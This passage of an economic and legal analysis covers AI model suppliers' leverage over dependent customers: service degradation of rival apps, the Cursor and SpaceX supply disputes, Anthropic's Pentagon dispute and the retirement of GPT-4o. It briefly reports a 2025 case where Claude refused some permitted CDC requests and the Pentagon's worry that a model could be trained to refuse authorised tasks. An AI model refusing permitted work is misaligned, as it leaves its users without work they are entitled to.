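The left side, 0.40 in the example, measures what the supplier gains from users who choose its app because the service behind it is better. The right side, 0.30, measures the access fees the supplier loses when poor service keeps rivals away. With the paper's standard setting for costs, the gap in service equals the difference between the two sides, 0.10, so the supplier's app gets 0.30 and its rivals get 0.20. If the access fee doubles and market shares stay the same, the supplier raises its rivals' service to 0.30 and the gap disappears. The same happens if rivals become twice as sensitive to poor service.

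Rivals can be worse off by less than the full gap. If the supplier in the example had no app of its own, it would give the app makers service of about 0.245. Competing with them lowers that to 0.20, which accounts for less than half of the gap. The rest comes from giving its own app good service, which benefits that app's users.

Several of the model's simplifications affect its result. It has a single supplier, although η partly allows for customers who switch to another. Rivals pay a flat fee, so the supplier loses money only when a rival stays away altogether. Real customers pay by the token, so poor service also reduces sales to those who remain, and the model therefore overstates the supplier's incentive to degrade service. The model also has no limit on computing capacity, which leads it to understate that incentive, as the toolmaker example showed.

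The paper also estimates service gaps for real companies, but its formula cannot produce them. It gives Google a gap of 0.27, although with the inputs it lists (α of 0.8, a margin of 0.4 and 20 rivals), the left side of the condition cannot exceed about 0.08 whatever the market shares. The condition is a useful guide to what matters, but the company scores are unreliable.

In an extension that adds lock-in, the supplier treats rivals equally until they have built their products around its model, then degrades their service until they are indifferent between staying and leaving. As in a hold-up, the switching cost limits how far the supplier can go, but the supplier gains in a different way. Poor service costs the customer money and saves the supplier only some computing, so a supplier that merely wanted more from a captive customer would do better to raise the fee. Degrading the service makes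 sense mainly if the supplier profits from the customer's weakness in the market they share.

As of April 2026, there was no public evidence that Anthropic gave Claude Code better service than competing tools. Developers had complained that Claude Opus 4.6 was getting worse, and some suspected Anthropic of diverting computing power to newer models, which Anthropic denied. *The Inference Bottleneck* rightly treats favoritism as something to test, because a capacity shortage would look much the same from outside. An auditor could send identical requests through Claude Code and through the API on the same day and compare speed, errors and usable text length. The test would be imperfect because Claude Code adds its own instructions and tools, so some of the difference would come from ordinary product design.

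### Cursor competes with its main supplier

Cursor, made by Anysphere, is a code editor like Windsurf's. Brookings describes it as built largely on Anthropic's models and as one of Anthropic's best customers. Anthropic's Claude Code then became one of Cursor's main competitors. Brookings cites an estimate that Cursor, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot had roughly equal shares of the market for coding tools, while *The Inference Bottleneck* puts Claude Code's share at 54%.

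Cursor's prices reflected its dependence on outside models. In June 2025 it replaced the fixed monthly number of fast requests in its $20 plan with $20 of usage at the model providers' prices. Many users used up the $20 quickly, and in July Cursor apologised and refunded unexpected charges. *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a year later Cursor was losing large customers to Claude Code after further price increases. Some companies avoided both Cursor and Claude Code by using open-source harnesses, the software that connects a model to a programmer's files and tools, and cut their bills by up to 97%.

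A model supplier that sells its own tool can undercut a toolmaker that resells its model, even when it charges everyone the same price for the model. Suppose a programmer uses tokens that cost $150 a month at list prices and cost the supplier $60 to provide. The supplier can sell its own tool for $100 a month and make $40. A toolmaker that charges $100 and pays list price loses $50. Competition lawyers call this a margin squeeze. Whether Cursor faced one depends on Anthropic's costs, which are not public.

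Cursor's best defence was to depend less on its suppliers. In October 2025 it released its own coding model, Composer. By August 2026 OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, according to its co-founder Michael Truell (quoted in 鲍, *OpenAI断供Cursor引爆编程AI洗牌*).

On 14 August 2026 Elon Musk's SpaceX bought Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, for shares at an implied value of $60 billion. SpaceX had absorbed Musk's AI company xAI in February, so Cursor now belonged to the developer of the Grok models. Ehsan (2026) reports in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* that Cursor brought in $608 million between the purchase and the end of September, a rate of about $4.6 billion a year.

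Two weeks after the purchase, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November. The contract let OpenAI cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it was giving the longest notice the contract allowed, which came to 76 days. It would provide no new models in the meantime. Cursor's users expect the latest model, so going without new ones could have hurt Cursor well before November.

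OpenAI's stated reason was distrust. It said Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. The admission concerned distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI was worried that a customer would use its models' outputs to become a stronger competitor.

Cursor's users could have partly worked around the cut-off by connecting their own OpenAI accounts. This would not have reproduced the features that depended on Cursor's own connection to the models (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*).

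The cut-off never happened. OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, and on 2 December announced a new agreement. The tool, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build two days earlier, now carries the whole GPT-6 family (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*). In return, OpenAI got stronger protections on how SpaceX can use its models and their outputs.

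This outcome looks more like bargaining than foreclosure, because OpenAI resumed selling once it had better terms. The bargaining was also mild. The contract let OpenAI cancel after a sale of Cursor, so SpaceX could have expected the demand, and because only 5% of the traffic was at stake, OpenAI had little of Cursor's investment to exploit.

### Why Anthropic kept supplying Cursor

By Kaplan's reasoning about Windsurf, Anthropic should have been the one to leave Cursor. In January 2026, it had blocked xAI, whose staff had been using Claude through Cursor. Seven months later, xAI's parent owned Cursor, yet Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor.

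The likely explanation is that Anthropic had come to depend on SpaceX. Jing, who worked on the US Federal Trade Commission's investigation of the AI industry, describes a $45 billion deal in April 2026 under which SpaceX supplies computing capacity to Anthropic. Anthropic could hurt Cursor by withdrawing Claude, but SpaceX could respond by withholding that capacity. Windsurf had no comparable way to respond. Jing worries instead that SpaceX can observe a competitor's use of computing power, and that the two may compete less hard while each earns money from the other.

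Access to competitors' models therefore changed little under SpaceX. Grok Build still offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as open models. It can also import settings from Claude Code and continue conversations from Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, according to 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026). These features make it easier for users of competing tools to switch to Grok Build. But SpaceX now has the same conflict of interest towards model suppliers that Anthropic has towards toolmakers, because it could make Grok the default and give competing models less prominence. Truell says the company is "continuing to double down" on model choice, but keeping this promise is in SpaceX's interest only as long as programmers would leave if they lost the choice.

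### Learning the customer's business

A supplier that sees how customers use its model might learn enough to replace them. Dinneen and Vagle (2026) argue in *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition* that AI companies have a strong incentive to do this because their valuations assume rapid growth into new markets. They say it is unclear whether any company is doing it.

In the earlier example, the law firm's lawyers send the assistant contracts, their own standing instructions and corrections to its mistakes. A supplier may learn little from one firm's corrections, but from those of a thousand firms it would learn how good lawyers review a contract, and it could build that into a product for the firms' clients. In February 2026 Anthropic released specialised tools for legal and financial work, and shares in the legal publishers RELX and Thomson Reuters fell. Nothing suggests that Anthropic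 used customers' documents to make those tools. It had little need to, because ordinary sales records would show which kinds of work customers pay for.

The main AI companies promise business customers not to train on their data, but Dinneen and Vagle find these promises too vague. Anthropic's terms state that it "may not train models on Customer Content", but don't specify whether it may use the content to write tests for new models or to improve the standing instructions it gives them. A summary of how thousands of customers use the product might not count as customer content. Customers would also struggle to detect a breach, because only the supplier knows what went into a model. Dinneen and Vagle recommend contracts that list what the supplier may do with the data and forbid everything else.

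A dependent customer may not be able to insist on such a clause. Anthropic does not offer Claude Fable 5 to organisations that require zero data retention. It says it needs the data for safety work and does not train on it. That may well be true, but the policy shows that a provider whose model is in demand can change its data terms along with the model.

Other laws offer limited help. A firm that sues over trade secrets must identify the specific secret, which is hard when the value lies in millions of ordinary prompts. American antitrust law generally treats a supplier's entry into its customer's market as extra competition. European law is more open to complaints about this, and Amazon promised the European Commission that it would stop using sellers' private data to compete with them. But such cases can take years, and the supplier may have learned what it wanted by then.

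This kind of learning also has practical limits. Much of what a good lawyer knows never appears in a prompt, and a client may want a firm it can hold responsible. A customer can also keep its most valuable work on an open-weight model it runs itself.

### Should a supplier have to serve its rivals?

Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using Claude "to build a competing product or service" without its approval. Brookings points out that Anthropic could apply this to any coding, legal or financial tool that competes with one of its own. The equivalent terms at OpenAI and Google cover only competing models. A company that builds tools on Claude therefore depends on Anthropic continuing to allow them, and the risk that Anthropic will object grows each time it enters a new market.

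Suppliers have good reasons to want to choose their customers. A company that spends billions of dollars on a model will spend less if it must hand the benefits to competitors. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025 because, it said, OpenAI had used Claude to test GPT-5 before its launch. Few people would expect a company to help a rival test a competing product. When capacity is short, some customers must go without, and it is reasonable to favour those who will still be buying next year.

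The case for a duty of fair access is that customers invested while the supplier was encouraging them to build. Toolmakers helped create the demand that Claude Code later served. If they expect to lose access once they succeed, they will invest less, just as Hart's power plant would. The small number of suppliers makes this problem worse. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received almost 90% of business spending on models at the end of 2025, and all three sell coding tools.

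US law imposes almost no such duty. Jing explains that the Supreme Court once held a monopolist liable for ending profitable dealings with a competitor in order to exclude it, but in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) it narrowed the rule to refusals that only an aim of harming competitors can explain. Windsurf would have struggled to meet that test because Anthropic had no monopoly and its shortage of capacity could also explain the refusal.

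Brookings favours a new rule against unreasonable discrimination between customers in similar positions. How that rule would apply to Windsurf depends on the meaning of "similar". Windsurf sold the same kind of product as Cursor and offered to pay, so by that standard Anthropic should have treated the two alike. But Windsurf's expected owner was Anthropic's largest competitor. The rule would have helped Windsurf only if ownership were not a legitimate reason to refuse, and Anthropic would then have had to supply that competitor.

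A narrower duty avoids that choice. The law could let a supplier end a contract openly and with reasonable notice, but require it, while the contract lasts, to give competing customers the same quality of service as others and to spread shortages among them. Customers can respond to an open refusal, as Windsurf did with Gemini, but they may never discover that their service has become slightly slower than a competitor's. *The Inference Bottleneck* proposes a similar rule for the largest suppliers, but tolerates some differences so that they still have a reason to invest. Under such a duty, Windsurf would still have lost Claude but would have had months to prepare, as Cursor did.

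## The Pentagon and Claude: a dispute over terms of use

Few companies that build on another company's AI model can change its terms of use. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to change Anthropic's. It had come to rely on Claude for classified work and wanted the right to use it for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions. When Anthropic refused to drop them, the government used powers that no private customer has. By October 2026 the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, and the two sides were still in court.

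### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Anthropic was the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified work, and until early 2026 Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the classified networks.

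The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is the fullest account of the dispute and rests largely on facts that neither side contested. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret clearance. From March 2025 it supplied special models called Claude Gov, and that July it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

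In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its restrictions on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law had been written without AI's capabilities in mind. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

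Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep adversaries from sabotaging or spying on military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on them six months to phase them out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He signed the formal decision on 3 March.

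### Two courts disagree

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The California court suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. It found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. It also found that Hegseth had no authority to order the contractors' boycott. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

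The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, took the opposite view of the second law. In April it refused to suspend the designation, and on 25 September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing authorised military work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work that contractors do for it.

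On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would agree to rehear it. There was no public sign of a settlement.

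### Seven months to replace a model

A source close to Palantir, the defence contractor that hosted Claude on the military's secure networks, told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple, but everything around the model took longer.

| Task | What it involves | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | Loading another model onto the network | Minutes |
| Approval | Passing security reviews before the model touches a classified system | Months |
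| Rewiring | Disconnecting Claude from each system that uses it, one at a time | Months |
| Retraining | Learning where the new model goes wrong and rebuilding customised workflows | Months |
| Contractors' products | Re-engineering products that contain Claude | Depends on the product |

Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office there "takes months and months and months". She also worried about errors during the changeover. Staff who had used Claude for months knew which of its answers needed checking. With a new model, they would keep looking for Claude's mistakes and could miss the new model's.

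Claude was easier to replace because it mostly summarised information on top of existing software and had no connection to weapons. If it had been carrying out long tasks by itself, the Pentagon would also have had to rebuild those processes.

In June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, more than three months into the phase-out. ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The classified systems took longer, and on 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, said that about 90% of classified work had moved off the company's models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Maven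 Smart System, Palantir's platform for analysing military data, had switched "months ago".

The Pentagon had planned to stop using Claude by the end of August. The BBC reported on 5 October that it had stopped, a little over seven months after Trump's order. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. The removal was still faster than the 18 to 48 months that Gartner estimated for replacing VMware, but the Pentagon had made it a priority at the highest level. A department with an ordinary request would probably have waited longer for approval.

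Civilian agencies stopped using Claude much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed it within a week. But switching a tool off is easier than replacing it, and on 2 March the health department was still telling staff to find out what depended on Claude and what else they could use.

Michael said that troops using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He had led the failed negotiations, so he is not a neutral judge. Another official told Vincent that as much could be done in twenty minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems, but blamed the difference mainly on features that GenAI.mil lacked, such as the ability to build agents.

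### What each side could threaten

| | Pentagon | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in the relationship | Security reviews, connections to Maven and other systems, staff experience | Vetting, Claude Gov models, work with partners such as Palantir |
| Outside option | Rival models that still needed approval | Its commercial customers |
| Threat as a party to the contract | Cancel an agreement worth up to $200 million | Supply no new models |
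| Threat as a government | Ban agencies and contractors from using Claude, or compel Anthropic to supply it | None |

Anthropic's threat was weaker than its position as sole supplier suggests, because the Pentagon ran its own copy of Claude. Anthropic could not see what staff typed into that copy, change it or shut it down. The Pentagon could have kept using it, though it would gradually have fallen behind newer models, whereas Windsurf lost most of its direct access to Claude within a week.

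As a customer, the Pentagon could threaten to withhold at most about $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times as much. Anthropic had a strong incentive to stress the damage, but the government did not rebut the estimate.

This goes beyond hold-up as economists usually describe it. A customer can normally take no more than the quasi-rent from a supplier, because a supplier that would lose more by staying will leave. Anthropic's fallback was its commercial business, but the boycott threatened that business too, so walking away from the Pentagon would not have protected it.

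The California court similarly distinguished between the contractual power the government uses when it ends a contract or chooses another supplier and the sovereign power it uses when it tells other companies whom they may trade with. The court gave the government less latitude when it used sovereign power to punish speech.

The same threat could discourage other suppliers. A company that spends 18 months on vetting and builds a special version of its product for the military needs some confidence that a disagreement over terms will lose it only that contract. Seventeen former officials from both parties made a related argument in October, warning that the D.C. Circuit's ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", Vincent (2026) reported in DefenseScoop.

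### Did Anthropic exploit the Pentagon's dependence?

According to the Pentagon, Anthropic made itself indispensable as a supplier and then tried to control military decisions. Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power" over operations. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either restriction. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

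The dispute was not hold-up in the usual sense, though a commander has good reason to object to phoning a supplier for permission. The two restrictions were in the terms before the Pentagon became dependent on Claude, and Anthropic had loosened its other terms since. The Pentagon was the side asking for a change. Amodei had also confirmed that Anthropic had no objection to the operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which a company exploiting a captive customer would not normally do.

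The Pentagon had a better argument about future models. Anthropic could train the next Claude to refuse certain tasks, whatever the contract said, so a customer that always needs the newest model has to trust its supplier's decisions about training. Something similar had already happened by accident in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

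The two courts disagreed mainly about whether this fear justified the designation. At the hearing in May, Katsas and another judge suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of Anthropic might together justify it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). But the California court said that the Pentagon tests every new Claude model before using it. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are hard to inspect, which left distrust of the company as the only reason to single it out.

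Officials' actions at the time suggest that they were bargaining at least as much as protecting themselves. They threatened either to ban Anthropic as a danger or to compel its help as a company essential to national security. These threats imply contradictory judgements of Anthropic, but both gave it more reason to agree. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a revised contract and wrote "I think we are very close here". If the Pentagon had feared secret sabotage, a signed contract would not have reassured it.

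The government did not give up Anthropic's technology altogether either. In April, news reports said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's new model, Mythos. This suggests that Anthropic still had something the government could not easily get elsewhere. It does not prove that the security concerns were invented, since different officials may have judged the risk differently.

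### Why a higher fee would not have settled it

Money was a small part of this dispute. Anthropic risked billions over two clauses in an agreement worth at most $100 million a year, and the Pentagon set out to replace a model that Hegseth had credited with "exquisite capabilities". If the dispute had been over a fee, the two sides could have compromised, but the right to decide how the military may use a model is much harder to divide.

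The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over who should hold the residual control rights, the power to decide whatever a contract leaves open. Under "all lawful purposes", the Pentagon could use Claude for anything the law did not forbid, including uses nobody had thought of when the parties signed. Anthropic objected that the law has gaps too. For example, if officials may lawfully buy location records and no law covers using AI to combine them into a profile of every resident, the Pentagon's wording would allow that use but Anthropic's would not.

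Either concession would also have affected other contracts. Hegseth had ordered the same wording for every AI supplier, and an exception for Anthropic would have given the others a reason to ask for one. Anthropic told the Pentagon that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". It had built much of its reputation with staff and customers on such limits, so a larger fee from one customer would have done little to make up for abandoning the limits.

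Anthropic could not enforce the restrictions by technical means, and it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it would have learned of a breach only if somebody told it. The restrictions still had some value, because officials generally try to follow a signed contract and a breach could have embarrassed the Pentagon if it became public. But they did not let Anthropic shut off the Pentagon's use of Claude, although some of the government's early statements implied that they did.

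### A second supplier or an agreed way out

Michael later said that depending on a single model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because any supplier might fall behind its rivals. If a second model had already passed security reviews, the Pentagon could have moved its most urgent work without waiting for approval. Its threat to switch suppliers would have been believable in January, and it would have had less reason to turn to emergency powers in February.

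A second supplier helps with a dispute over permitted use only if it offers different terms. OpenAI announced a deal for the Pentagon's classified networks within hours of the ban on Anthropic. Scientific American reports that OpenAI first accepted the demand for unrestricted use, then added limits on surveillance after a backlash from the public and its own staff. If the main AI companies face similar pressure from their employees, a customer that approves three of them could still face the same restriction from each.

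The Pentagon and Anthropic could also have agreed in advance that if they ended their relationship, Anthropic would keep supplying Claude on the existing terms for nine months. That would have covered the seven months that the move took. The main benefit would have been a negotiation without urgency, in which neither side needed a three-day deadline and Trump had no reason to threaten criminal penalties for failing to help. The clause would have added little technical security, since the Pentagon already had a working copy of Claude.

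Such a clause would have protected Anthropic less, because a supplier's contract with a government protects it only as far as the courts will enforce it. The clause could have guaranteed payment during the transition, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier immediately on national security grounds.

### Customers without a government's powers

A private company in the Pentagon's position would have had far less leverage. Suppose the law firm's provider announces that its assistant may no longer help with immigration cases. The firm can argue or pay $120,000 to switch, but it cannot order the provider's other clients to leave, so the provider would lose only one subscription out of thousands. Before it builds anything, the firm's best protection is to check which uses the provider forbids and whether the provider can change that list later.

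Some of the Pentagon's protection came from how it ran Claude. It had a fixed copy that the supplier could not alter remotely, and it tested each new version before adopting it. A large private customer could try to negotiate for the same arrangement. A company that uses a model through an ordinary API usually has neither protection, because the provider runs the model and can withdraw it.

The defence contractors' experience is more relevant to most businesses. They had accepted Anthropic's terms and had no dispute with the company, yet many had to reconsider products that contained Claude because their largest customer had banned it. Trade associations told the California court about terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which had no part in the dispute. More than a hundred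 business customers contacted Anthropic to ask how the ban affected them.

Anthropic was still willing to supply these companies, so no promise from it could have spared them the cost. They needed products that could run on another model, and companies that had already tested their products on one had less to rebuild.

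## The retirement of GPT-4o: when a provider withdraws a product people rely on

A contractor that builds on Claude can test a second model in advance, but someone who relies on the way one model talks may find no equivalent to test. Many people relied on the way OpenAI's GPT-4o talked. It was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days from May 2024. OpenAI removed it in August 2025, restored it within days when users protested, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite more protests.

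### Two removals in six months

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most ChatGPT users. Many users complained and subscribers began cancelling, according to *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025). The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan could keep GPT-4o. He added that OpenAI would "watch usage" when deciding how long to offer older models (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for all paying customers, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal (VentureBeat, *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*).

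On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. It said it had earlier restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. According to OpenAI, its newer models now had more personality and better support for creative work, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It said retiring old models let it concentrate on the ones most people used.

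The 0.1% figure may make the group look smaller than it was. Only paying customers could choose GPT-4o, so if the total included free users and one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. It is also 100,000 people for every 100 million users.

Developers who used GPT-4o through the API kept it for longer.

| Where customers lost GPT-4o | Date | Notice |
|---|---|---|
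| ChatGPT, first removal | 7 August 2025 | A day at most |
| ChatGPT, retirement | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| API, the version made for ChatGPT | 17 February 2026 | 91 days |
| API, remaining fixed versions from 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 92 days |

Business and education customers could also use GPT-4o until 3 April 2026 inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up with a customer's own instructions (OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). Subscribers with the skills to move to the API could not get exactly the same model there. Wu (2026) points out in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI never released a fixed copy of the later GPT-4o that ChatGPT users knew. The newest fixed copy dates from November 2024.

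### How a better model can leave a user worse off

Suppose GPT-4o and GPT-5 each cost $20 a month, and a new customer would value GPT-4o at $30 and GPT-5 at $35. GPT-5 is the better buy for that customer. But a novelist who has spent a year learning which prompts bring out GPT-4o's best ideas might value it at $50. When OpenAI replaces it with GPT-5, which the novelist also values at $35, the novelist's monthly benefit after subtracting the price falls from $30 to $15.

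The novelist has lost a relationship-specific investment, but it was specific to one model's behaviour and not to OpenAI, so neither a rival nor a cheaper or more capable successor can restore it. The loss also doesn't show up in OpenAI's accounts, because GPT-5 is still worth more to the novelist than its price, and the novelist keeps paying the $20.

OpenAI destroyed the value of users' investment in GPT-4o without capturing any of it, so the retirement was not hold-up. The August restoration came closer to hold-up, since people who had used GPT-4o for free now had to pay $20 a month to get it back, but nothing suggests that OpenAI removed the model for that purpose.

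A novelist can also learn to work with GPT-5. If the $15 monthly loss shrinks steadily to nothing over a year, it adds up to about $90. For someone attached to GPT-4o as a companion, the loss may last much longer. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a user whose companion was called Rui: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Such a user can take a name and saved memories to another service, but not the behaviour that made Rui familiar. Emotional attachment is therefore a switching cost that a rival can't easily offset with a discount.

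### What research shows about attachment

Lai and a second researcher read 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o, 13% described depending on it for work or similar tasks, and 6% did both. Few mentioned moving to another service.

Wu covered a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a relationship and 28% the lack of an equivalent alternative. An AI model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts, and Wu has so far published only preliminary human checks of the reasons it assigned. Both studies sampled people who had joined a protest, so they can't show how common such attachment was among all ChatGPT users.

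The best evidence of harm comes from an earlier case involving Replika, an AI companion app. Roughly half of its users had a romantic relationship with their companion. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Replika responded by removing erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users everywhere, and companions that had flirted the day before now answered "let's change the subject".

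*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 3,072 posts in Replika's Reddit communities from before the change with 9,721 from the weeks after it. Negative posts rose from 23 to 141 a day, and from about 25% to 38% of the total. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total, and posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321. No similar shift in mood occurred in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update. But the mental health counts are small, and upset users may simply have posted more.

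De Freitas and colleagues also asked 120 Replika users to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they would mourn various losses. Losing their Replika scored 64, against 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet. The researchers recruited these users from Replika's online communities, where the most devoted are likely to gather.

In one experiment, 302 users of companion apps imagined different updates. Those told that nothing had changed scored 14 for mourning, while those told that their companion now understood language much better scored 21. The increase is small, but it supports the economic argument that existing users can lose something even when a product improves.

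### Why only the first protest worked

Replika also gave in. Many of its customers were paying for the feature it removed, and seven weeks later it let everyone who had joined before 1 February 2023 return to their old companion.

OpenAI was in a similar position in August 2025. GPT-4o had been the default until the day of the change, so removing it affected a large part of OpenAI's business at once. GPT-5 also gave a bad first impression, partly because a fault in the system that chose between models made GPT-5 seem, in Altman's words, "way dumber". OpenAI could quickly calm customers by bringing back a model it had been running days earlier.

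By February most GPT-4o users had moved on. The restraint condition from the Fisher Body case, which compares a supplier's gain from a harmful act with the business it would lose, helps explain why the outcome differed from August's. OpenAI has not published its cancellations, so the figures here are invented. Suppose 5 million subscribers missed GPT-4o in August and a tenth were ready to cancel. At $240 a year each, OpenAI stood to lose $120 million a year. If only 100,000 still used it in February and half were ready to cancel, the loss would be $12 million a year. The actual loss could easily have shrunk by that much.

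Wu found that posting peaked around the February retirement, and the posts in the whole sample had drawn 58 million views. This publicity wasn't enough to restrain OpenAI. Publicity restrains a supplier only if it drives away other customers, and few people who had started with GPT-5 would have cancelled over a model they had never used.

The protesters' main argument, that nothing else would do, also weakened their threat to leave, because a supplier is unlikely to be alarmed when such customers mention a rival. Only 2% of the posts Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives. Each person also had little reason to do more than post. A novelist who stands to lose $90 won't hire a lawyer, even if 100,000 such losses add up to $9 million.

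The protests may have led OpenAI to give longer notice of later retirements. In 2026, it gave 30 days' notice before retiring GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT and 90 days' notice before retiring o3 (OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*), though it did not link the longer periods to GPT-4o.

### How much notice developers get

Businesses that use the API can plan around the minimum notice periods that providers publish. The table shows those of OpenAI and Anthropic as of December 2026.

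| Provider and type of model | Minimum notice | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available | 6 months | GPT-5, 11 June to 11 December 2026 |
| OpenAI, specialised variants and image models | 3 months | GPT-5.3 Codex, 1 October 2026 to 1 April 2027 |
| OpenAI, previews | As little as 2 weeks | – |
| Anthropic, publicly released | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5, 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027 |

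GPT-4o got about half the notice that OpenAI's policy sets for generally available models. The policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (Digital Matters, 2026) noted that OpenAI gave no reason. Someone complained on OpenAI's developer forum that the shutdown came "without required notice". By mid-November the post had 200 views and no replies.

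In autumn 2024, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months' notice before retiring any but its oldest models, and guaranteed each new model for at least a year from launch. The current policy, *Model deprecations*, promises at least 60 days' notice. It still gives a tentative earliest retirement date for each model, usually a year after release, so customers who adopt a new model promptly have longer to plan. But a business that chose Anthropic for the six months' notice had no say in the change. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they run, and these can differ from Anthropic's.

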